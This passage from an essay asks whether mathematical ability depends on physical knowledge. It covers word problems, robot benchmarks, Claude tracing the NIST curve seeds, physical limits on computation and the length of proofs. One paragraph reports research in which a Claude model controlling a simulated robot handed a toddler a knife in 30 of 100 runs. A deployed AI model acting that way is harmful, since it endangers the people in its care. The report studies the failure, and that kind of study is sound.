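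Fourier's sine waves can also turn up in a calculation. One starts with the row 0, 0, 16, 0, 0 and keeps the two end numbers at zero. Each step replaces the three inner numbers at once, and each new number is the sum of half the old one and a quarter of each of its neighbours. The row becomes 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, then 0, 4, 6, 4, 0, then 0, 3.5, 5, 3.5, 0. The second number is now 0.70 times the middle one. In a single arch of a sine wave the ratio would be 0.707, and the next step brings it to 0.706. The rule is a crude version of the heat equation, but a system can follow it without having felt heat. The same rule also describes the chances in a random walk, so someone might have come across it through probability.

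Ideas from physics can also be learned from text. Morrison wrote his 1992 paper as a guide for mathematicians. It put the string theorists' calculation into terms that geometers knew and left out some of the physical arguments. A geometer could use it without doing experiments, and so could a system that only exchanges messages. The system would still depend on people who had studied the physical world, but only through their papers.

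Jutla and Sharma say that automated provers such as AlphaProof support their view, because these systems learned from human mathematics that already contains centuries of patterns from physics. That argument doesn't apply to AlphaGeometry, which solved olympiad problems without learning from human proofs. But olympiad geometry is a narrow field with well-known techniques, so AlphaGeometry's success doesn't show that a system could invent everything it needs for research.

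General-purpose models, which have read a great deal about physics and many other subjects, have gone further. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes one that solved a prominent, long-standing problem on its own, using a surprising construction that experts had missed. Mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked and simplified the proof. The model had no body or laboratory, so its ideas had to come from text and its own reasoning. Nobody can tell from the proof whether the model's reading about physics helped.

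Jutla and Sharma's conclusion about AI is milder than their title suggests. They say a creative machine needs a vast store of patterns from many fields, and they think this justifies the enormous size of language models. They do not argue that it needs senses or a body. Their one reservation concerns new basic concepts, such as Henri Lebesgue's theory of measure, which extended the idea of length to very irregular sets. They think today's models combine existing concepts well but struggle to invent new ones, and that nature "in its raw form" may be the only source of those. But Lebesgue developed his theory in 1902 without measuring anything. By Jutla and Sharma's account, he was largely trying to solve problems about Fourier series, which he could have read about in other mathematicians' work.

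## Problems that need facts about the world

Lebesgue could find problems already written as mathematics in other mathematicians' papers. Many other problems start as descriptions of buses, coins or water. Someone has to turn the description into mathematics before calculating or proving anything, and this step requires facts that the axioms don't contain.

### The bus problem

In the early 1980s, a US national test asked 13-year-olds how many buses the army would need to take 1,128 soldiers to a training site if each bus held 36. Dividing 1,128 by 36 gives 31 with 12 left over. The last 12 soldiers need a bus too, so the answer is 32.

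Thomas Carpenter and colleagues published the results in 1983. About 70% of the pupils did the division correctly, but only 23% of all pupils answered 32. Another 29% answered "31 remainder 12", and 18% answered 31. These pupils surely knew that nobody can order a third of a bus, but they didn't use that knowledge, perhaps because most school exercises require nothing after the division.

A proof checker would not have caught their mistake. One could put the problem into symbols in two ways:

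- Find the smallest whole number n for which 36n ≥ 1,128.
- Find the largest whole number n for which 36n ≤ 1,128.

The first version's answer is 32 and the second's is 31, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either. The second is a valid problem about how many buses the soldiers can fill. Lean checks whether each step follows from the axioms, and neither the axioms nor the steps refer to soldiers. If you added an axiom that every soldier gets a seat, Lean could reject 31. But it could not check whether that axiom was true of the army, so a person would still have to get it right.

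The answer 32 also depends on assumptions that the question doesn't state and that most readers make without noticing. If a bus could come back for another load, one bus could move everyone in 32 trips. If soldiers could stand, 31 buses would be enough, with at most one person standing in each.

Other school problems treat the remainder differently. In a question from a later round of the same national test, printed in Education Week (1997), a teacher forms as many teams of 8 as possible from 34 students and makes the rest substitutes. The division gives 4 remainder 2, and the remainder is the answer. A scoring guide from the New York State Education Department (2024) gives credit for rounding down, because a buyer with enough money for 18 soccer balls and some money left over can't buy a 19th. American schools now teach this skill explicitly. The fourth-grade standard that Achieve the Core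 quotes includes problems "in which remainders must be interpreted".

Another question in Education Week concerned a car whose odometer reads 41,256.9 miles when a sign warns of a detour 1,200 feet ahead. A mile is 5,280 feet, so the detour is about 0.2 miles away, and the odometer will read 41,257.1 when the car reaches it. One of the wrong options was 42,456.9, which you get by adding 1,200 to the reading correctly but treating the feet as miles.

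### What word problems take for granted

The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that problems like these require knowledge of mathematics, language, and facts about the world, including how to express those facts mathematically. People easily overlook the facts because everyone past early childhood knows them.

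In one of his examples, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and she then gives him half of her pennies. George can make 31 cents only with a quarter and six pennies, which leaves him 61 cents. Harriet now has ten pennies and gives him five, so he ends up with 66 cents. To work this out, you have to know what the coins are worth and that George no longer has a coin once he gives it away.

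Another example needs some physics. Someone pours 200 cubic centimetres of water into a cylinder 8 cm across, then sets a solid rock cube, 4 cm on each side, flat on the bottom. How high is the water? If the water covers the cube, the two together fill 200 + 64 = 264 cubic centimetres, so the height is

264 ÷ (π × 4²) ≈ 5.25 cm

This is higher than the cube, so the water covers it. The calculation assumes that water keeps its volume when it changes shape, and that rock and water can't occupy the same space.

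Davis sorts problems by the knowledge they need:

| Type of problem | Example | Needed besides mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Solve x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 | Notation |
| Purely mathematical word problem | Find a prime p for which p + 36 is a square | Language |
| Commonsense word problem | George's coins, or the rock in the water | Language and everyday knowledge |
| Other real-world word problem | How many days older was George Washington than Abraham Lincoln? | Language and particular facts, or an expert's knowledge |

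The prime number problem is written in English, but its solution uses no facts from outside mathematics. If p + 36 = n², then p = (n − 6)(n + 6). A prime's only factors are 1 and itself, so n − 6 must be 1, which makes n = 7 and p = 13.

According to Davis, problems that need real-world knowledge are common in school mathematics, rarer in introductory college courses, and extremely rare in advanced college mathematics. They remain common in advanced courses in subjects that apply mathematics. He gives no counts, and he is describing courses rather than research. But if he is right, a system that fails the bus problem might still do well at research in pure mathematics.

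Davis drew much the same conclusion. He doubted that weakness at word problems would stop an AI system from proving theorems given as formal statements. Human mathematicians may use common sense when they search for proofs, but a machine might not need to. Similarly, the best chess programs play very good chess even though they can't name a fork or a pin.

Davis expected common sense to matter much more in applications. Physicists can't prove from first principles that a gravitational wave detector works, because they have to understand its physical parts. Someone who uses a mathematical model has to know which of its features match reality and which are simplifications. Davis suggested, with less confidence, that a machine might need common sense to read papers that mathematicians write for one another.

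### Correct mathematics about the wrong situation

Davis also describes a problem in which Joe says that he and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. GPT-4, with help from the calculation program Wolfram Alpha, answered that this could not be true.

That answer can be proved if the lake is a single point. Joe could walk 10 miles to the point and then 10 miles to Beth's house, so they could live at most 20 miles apart. But Lake Michigan is about 300 miles long, so the two could easily live near different parts of the shore. A checker could go through every step of the proof about the point without finding an error.

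An old Chinese fable contains a similar mistake. A man wants to carry a long pole through a city gate, but it is too tall when held upright and too wide when held sideways. An old man advises him to saw it in half, and he does. In Microsoft Research's *Teaching LLMs to think*, the researcher Xian Zhang explains that language models have struggled with this problem because they treat it as two-dimensional. The solution is to use the third dimension and carry the pole through end first.

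Suppose the gate is 3 metres wide and 4 metres high. The longest pole that fits flat against the opening lies along the diagonal, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. A 6-metre pole therefore can't fit this way, which is a theorem of plane geometry. But the man can carry a pole of any length through the gate if he points it in the direction he is walking.

Zhang attributes the models' mistake to training on text, which leaves them without an internal model of the physical world. The fable gives some reason for caution about this explanation, since both men missed the solution despite living in three dimensions all their lives. The missing fact also fits into one sentence: people walk through a gate, so the pole can point forwards. A system that works with coordinates can handle three dimensions as well as two, but someone has to tell it that the problem has three.

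### Older failures and newer tests

Davis wrote that, as of May 2023, no AI system could reliably solve elementary word problems. One cause was that models learned superficial clues. He describes a model that had apparently learned to multiply when it saw the word "every" and divide when it saw "each". It could work out how many letters John delivered if he left 3 at every house and visited 8 houses. But it went wrong when told that John left 3 letters at every house and 24 in all, and asked how many houses he visited. Like the pupils' wrong answers about buses, the model's correct answers did not show whether it understood the situation in the problem.

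In 2024, Apple researchers led by Iman Mirzadeh tested language models by adding irrelevant details to school math problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The kiwis' size doesn't affect how many there are, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

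Those models are now several generations old. The latest ones handle everyday situations well when someone describes them in words. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that five Claude models from the AI company Anthropic almost always behaved sensibly in six written scenarios. The scenarios tested safe behaviour rather than arithmetic, but they also required everyday knowledge, such as what not to give a small child.

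The researchers then put the same models in control of a simulated robot in the same situations, and the models often misunderstood their surroundings. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the numbers don't show how often such failures would happen in practice. But because the models and situations stayed the same, the comparison separates having everyday knowledge from recognising when it applies. A model controlling a robot has to pick out the objects that matter, because nobody has already selected them for it in a written description.

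In a bus problem, too, someone has to count the soldiers and the seats before anyone can turn "1,128 soldiers, 36 to a bus" into an inequality. A system with message-only access never has to do this, because the people who send the messages have already done it.

### Mathematics and robot control in 2026

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026.

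The latest models are much less reliable at physical tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts and could keep its notes and code for ten scored attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, the robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

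These models are good at research mathematics but poor at handling objects, which is evidence that mathematical skill doesn't depend on bodily skill. It is much weaker evidence about whether mathematics depends on physical knowledge, because the models were trained on a great deal of text about water, dishes and laundry.

The two scores also come from different models, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-6.2 Astra, the later model, is probably at least as good at mathematics. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Artificial Analysis could have raised the score by including more tasks like the piano, or lowered it by including more like the laundry, so 61% and 97.6% are not on the same scale. Most adults could load a dishwasher but would make no progress on a Tier 4 problem. Yet an adult who had only five practice attempts at steering a robot by writing code might also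 do badly with the laundry, despite knowing about clothes.

Robot control is also improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least 80% of attempts rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then reached 43% three months later. General language models now hold the top two places in the ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots, though most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures are consistent with the others in showing a real gap that may not last.

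Sometimes a few words supply the missing physical knowledge. A Chinese report on another simulated test, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers added an instruction to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. In the same test, general models did better than specialised robot programs at spatial understanding but worse at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. A single added sentence is unlikely to make a robot good at pouring, even if the model can use a fact about handles once it is given one.

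### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Knowledge of the world can also suggest an answer that a calculation then confirms. In October 2026, an internal research version of Claude worked out the origin of some numbers that much of the internet's security depends on.

Many websites prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives the form of the main ones:

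y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

Here "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by the prime number p counts. The signatures are safe because certain calculations with points on the curve are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For a few unusual values of b, someone who knew the right method might be able to reverse them easily.

To prevent this, the standard calculates b from a *seed*, a 160-bit number. A hash function scrambles the seed so thoroughly that nobody can aim for a particular b. But someone could still try many seeds and keep one that gave a weak curve. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the agency gave no explanation for them. Cook notes that the NSA had put a backdoor into a different standard, so people had some reason to be suspicious.

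Jerry Solinas of the NSA remembered making the seeds by hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People tried many such phrases without success, and in 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the Anthropic employee who gave Claude the problem didn't mention the joke. Claude solved the problem in under half an hour.

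Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarises how. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used a random number generator from the standard C programming library of the 1990s. This generator calculates each number from the one before:

new = (25,214,903,917 × old + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

Programmers often started it with the time on the computer's clock, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.

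The generator's numbers look random, but anyone who knows one of them in full can work backwards to the earlier ones. In a smaller version with the rule new = (5 × old + 3) mod 16, the number 7 gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16. Subtracting 3 from 6 and multiplying by 13 gives 39, which leaves a remainder of 7, the original number. Multiplying by 13 undoes multiplying by 5 because 5 × 13 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 1.

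Claude first noticed that some seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block, a pattern that one form of this generator would produce. The seeds for the main curves contained only part of each generated number, so Claude used a standard mathematical method to recover the missing parts. It then ran the generator backwards and reached starting values that were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the starting value was 871,696,354, which is 1:52 a.m. Greenwich time on 16 August 1997. The NSA's program had cut the generator's output into 20-byte pieces and tried each one as a seed. The 1,842nd piece is the seed that NIST published.

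In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports writing a separate program that produced the same seeds. Luck can't explain the match. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and no published seed on Valsorda's list comes later than the 7,026th piece, so there are about 4 × 10¹¹ seeds to try. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ 160-bit numbers, so a random one would match about once in 3 × 10³⁶ attempts.

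Claude needed to know about programmers and their habits, which it could learn from text. It could not have deduced from axioms alone that an NSA mathematician in 1997 used a common random number generator and started it from the clock. Cook points out that much of the search was brute force and the cleverness lay in choosing which possibilities to try. People also relied on Solinas's memory for knowledge about the world, and searched for a joke that had nothing to do with the seeds. Someone can check Claude's answer without knowing this history, using only the starting values and the rule.

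The result also makes a backdoor much less plausible. One proposed way of planting a weak curve would have needed about 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Valsorda estimates that someone who could pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable seeds after it, would have had only about 2³⁰. It is still unclear why the NSA published only about half of the seeds that would have worked. For P-256, the 876th piece would have worked as well as the 1,842nd. Valsorda found no good explanation and suggests that the program may have had a bug.

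## The time, energy and memory that mathematics takes

Tracing the NSA's seeds took a computer, some electricity and a little under half an hour, none of which appear in the answer. Every actual calculation uses *physical resources*: time, energy, memory and machinery. But using them doesn't require knowing about them. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes without knowing that his brain needed oxygen.

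Even a system with no knowledge of the world therefore depends on the world to run. The laws of physics limit how long a calculation it can finish and how little energy it can use. It is harder to say whether they also limit which theorems it can prove, and the answer depends largely on how long the proofs are.

### A century of steps

In his 1948 report, Turing estimated the largest number of steps a practical computation could take. He supposed that each step takes at least as long as light needs to cross one centimetre, and that the machine runs for 100 years. Light travels 3 × 10¹⁰ centimetres a second, so the machine can take at most 3 × 10¹⁰ steps a second. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, which allows about 10²⁰ steps.

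That is enough for almost any ordinary calculation, but not for blind search. Trying the 10³⁰ sequences of moves in the earlier example, at one per step, would take ten billion centuries. Many machines could share the search, but Turing's limit would still apply to any calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous step.

Turing also pointed out that heat makes very long computations unreliable, because the random motion of atoms occasionally jolts part of a machine into the wrong state. If the chance of an error at each step is p, the chance of N steps without an error is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). A machine that makes one error in 10²⁰ steps on average has a 37% chance of completing the 10²⁰ steps of Turing's century without an error.

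Engineers can make such errors much rarer with little extra energy. In a simple model, a part changes state by accident only if a jolt carries it over an energy barrier E, and the chance of this is about e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A barrier of 46kT reduces the chance to about 10⁻²⁰, and doubling the barrier reduces it to about 10⁻⁴⁰, but no finite barrier reduces it to zero.

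### The cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

kT ln 2

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so the bit no longer shows whether it was 0 or 1. But under the laws of motion, two different states of the whole world never become the same state, so the difference must survive somewhere in the surroundings, usually as heat. At 300 degrees above absolute zero, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

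If a machine erased one bit at each of Turing's 10²⁰ steps, the minimum energy required would be 0.3 joules, about enough to lift an apple 30 centimetres. Actual computers use about a billion times the minimum, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), so they would need about 80 kilowatt-hours for the same computation. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the physical minimum can account for very little of that.

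Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains that a program can do any deterministic computation in steps that can each be exactly undone, if it keeps a copy of its input. For example, if y starts at 0, "add x to y" copies x into y, and "subtract x from y" undoes the copying. A reversible proof checker would have to keep the proof, because the proof can't be recovered from the verdict "accepted" alone.

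A reversible computer may need extra memory to record its intermediate results, or extra time to undo them. Condon and colleagues say that nobody knows whether every computation has a reversible version that needs only a constant multiple of the original time and memory. They also note that reversible machines are not yet ready for wide use.

The heat released by erasing a bit can sometimes be recovered. Condon and colleagues give the example of a single particle in a cylinder, which represents 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when it is in the bottom half. Pushing a piston down slowly forces the particle into the bottom half, which erases the bit and releases heat. Letting the piston rise just as slowly gives back all the work, although the bit is then random again. Bennett points out that this works only for random bits. The bits in an ordinary computation are determined by its input,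 so erasing them in the usual way wastes energy.

There is also a limit on speed. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculates that a machine with energy E can perform at most

2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't raise the total, because each part then works more slowly. The machine's memory has a limit too, set by its entropy, which measures how many different states its matter can be in.

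Lloyd doesn't promise that anyone will reach these limits. An ordinary laptop is far slower, partly because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its parts and isn't used for computing. A law of propositional logic with 300 letters has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. At one operation per case, even the ultimate laptop would take about 10³² years to try them all, so testing the law would require a better method.

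### Whether physical law decides which proofs are possible

Deutsch and colleagues think that physics has a deeper role in proof than determining how much time and other resources it takes. They argue that a computation that ends with a definite output proves the theorem that its program can produce that output. Computations are physical processes, so the laws of physics determine which computations can happen, and therefore which proofs anyone can carry out.

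Their simplest example is a half-silvered mirror. A particle of light that hits the mirror either passes through or bounces off, with equal probability. If 0 and 1 stand for the two possible paths, light that starts on path 0 and meets two mirrors in a row always ends on path 1, and light that starts on path 1 always ends on path 0. If each mirror worked like a coin toss, the light would end on each path half the time. Together the two mirrors perform the logical operation "not", so each one performs a kind of square root of "not".

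Quantum theory explains this by giving each possible route an *amplitude*, a number that can be negative or complex. At each mirror, the amplitude is i/√2 for keeping the same value and 1/√2 for switching. Light can get from 0 back to 0 by keeping its value twice or by switching twice, and the amplitudes for these routes cancel:

(i/√2)(i/√2) + (1/√2)(1/√2) = −1/2 + 1/2 = 0

Nobody would have guessed from logic alone that such an operation could exist. Quantum computers use the same kind of cancellation to suppress wrong answers. In 1994, Peter Shor found an efficient way for them to split large numbers into prime factors, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on ordinary computers. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that studying physics taught mathematicians that factoring is practical.

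However, an ordinary computer can calculate the same amplitudes, though it may need exponentially more time. Quantum physics therefore changes which theorems people can prove in practice, but not which ones a Turing machine could prove with unlimited resources. The proof that Shor's method works is ordinary mathematics, and would be correct even in a world where nobody could build a quantum computer.

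Other laws of physics might also make it possible to learn that a mathematical statement is true without a finite proof. Some solutions to the equations of general relativity describe a universe in which a computer could run forever while an observer waits only a finite time for its signal. Such a computer could test Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and send a signal if it found an exception. An observer who had received no signal by the deadline would know that the conjecture is true. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* accepts that such a process would count as a computation if it were physically possible, but calls it a mathematical toy if it is not.

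On the usual definition, this observer has not proved anything. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, prefers to treat proof, like geometry, as part of the physical world. Even so, anyone who thinks the conjecture was already true or false before the deadline can say that physics only gave the observer a way to find out. *Passages of Proof* makes the same distinction for quantum computers, which may leave mathematical objects unchanged but affect how people learn about them.

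*Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* quotes a similar concession from Deutsch. He thinks the laws of physics happen to allow machines that add and multiply. If they did not, people might still know about those operations and use them in proofs, but could not perform them.

The argument therefore concerns access to theorems, not their truth. It also does not show that a system must know any physics. The people who design a quantum computer need to understand quantum theory, but a system that sends problems to the computer needs only the instructions for using it.

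### A short argument with an impossibly long proof

Some proofs are too long for any machine, whatever its design. The logician George Boolos published a striking example in 1987, which Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out in full. It has five premises, given here with ordinary numbers:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
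- 1 has property D.
- If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. It obviously follows, since f(5, 5) is a whole number and D passes from each whole number to the next. But f grows extremely fast:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

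The first row doubles x, and the second row raises 2 to the power x. The third row stacks up powers, so f(3, 4) is 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power 2. A stack of five twos is a number with 19,729 digits.

The direct proof starts from 1 and applies the last premise repeatedly. Showing that f(2, 3) has property D takes seven applications, because f(2, 3) is 8. For f(3, 4) it takes 65,535. For f(5, 5), nothing in the universe could write out the steps. Boolos showed that no proof of the f(5, 5) case is short enough to write out in a standard textbook system of first-order logic, where "every" can refer to every object but not to every property. Any such proof has at least f(4, 4) symbols, the last number in the table.

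*Second-order logic* also allows statements about every property, and in it the proof fits on a page or two. Call a property *inductive* if 1 has it and it passes from each number to the next. Let N be the collection of things that have every inductive property. Then 1 is in N, and whenever x is in N, so is x + 1. The main step is to show that if n and x are in N, f(n, x) is too:

- For n = 1, the values of f start at 2 and go up by 2, so they all stay in N.
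- Suppose that the claim holds for n. For n + 1, the values start at 2, which is in N. Each later value comes from applying f(n, …) to the value before it. If that value is in N, so is the next one, because the claim holds for n.

The number 5 is in N, so f(5, 5) is in N and has every inductive property, including D. The proof never calculates f(5, 5). Ketland used Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, to quickly verify a version in 14 lemmas.

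Finding this proof depends mostly on thinking of the right definition. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave the premises to several automatic provers for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. None could solve the problem unaided, but when given one or two definitions, such as "inductive", the provers discovered the necessary lemmas and finished the proof. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto say that this takes milliseconds, and that the provers' methods are generally too weak to come up with such definitions. The right definition helps more than any increase in computing power could, and it contains no facts about the physical world.

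Gödel had announced a general result of this kind in 1936. One can arrange arithmetic in levels: the lowest is about numbers, the next is also about sets of numbers, and the one after that is also about sets of those sets. Going up a level makes some proofs of lower-level theorems much shorter, and no formula that a program could calculate limits how much shorter. For example, some theorem has an n-step proof at the higher level but needs more than 10ⁿ steps at the lower level. Gödel never published a proof of his result. Buss gave the first publicly known one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

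The statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement shorter than a googolplex of symbols" shows how this can happen. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If there were a shorter proof, the statement would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove it false by checking that proof. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the statement and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof that short, and the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can still prove the statement by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it. But anyone who adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove it in a few lines.

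### A proof of 200 terabytes

Some proofs are short enough for a computer to store but too long for anyone to read. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, by Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), used such a proof to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as in 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer.

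The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A computer can check a successful colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that every colouring fails at 7,825 is much harder, because the number of possible colourings has 2,356 digits.

Heule and colleagues turned the question into propositional logic, with one variable for each number. Each triple adds two conditions, that its numbers are not all red and that they are not all blue. They dropped triples that could not affect the answer, and fixed the colour of 2,520, since swapping red and blue throughout does not affect whether a colouring works. They then split the problem into a million cases, and each case into many more, so that solvers could quickly find a contradiction in each. The work took about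 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores.

The resulting proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it. Computers took about 16,000 processor-hours to check it. Even after compression it was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the full proof.

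A person can at least follow the last step. In every successful colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other one. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

so neither colour works for 7,825. The reason those four numbers must have those colours is buried in the computation. Heule and colleagues don't know whether a shorter, readable proof exists. Boolos's example gives some reason to hope for one, since a good definition might replace most of the cases, but for some theorems there may be nothing better than a huge list.

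The effort behind AI proofs is harder to compare. Minimo trained for at most 16 hours on one graphics processor, while OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. That makes about 880,000 agent-hours, but an agent-hour is not a fixed amount of computation. The total also excludes training the model, which can take far more computation than using it on any one problem.

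### Knowing one's own budget

A system can use all these resources without knowing what they are, but it may do better if it knows how much it has left. Suppose it has two methods for solving a problem. Method A uses 100 units and works one time in five. Method B uses 950 units and works three times in five. The system can try each method once, and the methods succeed or fail independently.

With 500 units, the system can try only A. With 1,000 units it can try either but not both, so it should choose B. With 1,050 units it can try both, which raises its chance of success to 68%. It should start with A, because that order uses 860 units on average, compared with 990 if it starts with B. The calculation is the same whether the units are seconds, joules or dollars.

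After early experiments, Heule and colleagues estimated that their first method would take 300,000 processor-hours, so they adjusted it until it needed 35,000. They chose a million cases partly because a million divides evenly among 800 cores. For these decisions they needed to know the number of cores and the running times, but not how a processor works.

Energy can also affect the choice of method. For example, a circuit that determines whether a million bits are all 1 can check them one at a time, which takes about a million steps, or combine the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds. Condon and colleagues prove that, for random inputs, the unrecoverable heat from the fast circuit grows in proportion to the number of bits, while the heat from the slow one stays below a fixed amount. Discovering this took physics, but a system choosing between the circuits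 only needs to know how much time each takes and how much heat it produces.

In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel imagined a machine that could tell whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. If its running time grew only in proportion to n or n², mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Gödel thought that a machine this fast might exist. Buss (2021), who quotes part of the letter in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, points out that it would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Buss argues that this is implausible because mathematics seems inherently difficult.

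Without Gödel's machine, a system can still stop searching for a proof at a set limit, though stopping gives it less information. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so a realistic search covers only a tiny fraction of the possible proofs. A first-order prover working on Boolos's inference will reach any realistic limit before it finds a proof, so it would do better to devote some of its effort to looking for new definitions.

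The system doesn't always need information about its limit. Minimo's searches end after 1,000 positions because its developers set that number, and its training doesn't include the reason. If a system manages its own computing resources, someone has to send it the limit, which takes only one message, because the axioms of arithmetic don't imply how much electricity is available. The system can then count its own steps, but with message-only access it can't determine whether a million steps took a second or a year unless someone sends it the time.

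## Checking a proof that arrives as a file

A system with message-only access can send a finished proof as a file, but the reader then has to decide whether to believe it. Nobody can personally check every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A system that people know only through its messages may have no reputation to rely on, in which case the reader has only the file to judge by.

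### From the file to the kernel

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof. Authors rarely write out the proof in full. They mostly use *tactics*, small programs that fill in steps, such as simplifying both sides of an equation. Lean runs the tactics to produce a complete formal proof, which it stores as one long expression instead of a numbered list of steps. A small program at Lean's core, the *kernel*, then checks this expression, so according to Lean's manual, a faulty tactic doesn't make the result unreliable.

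Suppose an earlier theorem, square_even, proves that if n is even then n² is even, and another, six_even, proves that 6 is even. The expression

square_even 6 six_even

is then a proof that 6² is even. The kernel puts 6 in place of n in square_even, which now requires a proof that 6 is even. It looks up what six_even proves, compares the two statements, and accepts the step because they match. If the author had supplied a proof that 8 is even, the kernel would have rejected it.

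The kernel can also expand definitions and do calculations, so it treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same number. This makes it more complicated than a checker for the five-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2, and more likely to contain bugs.

### What each check rules out

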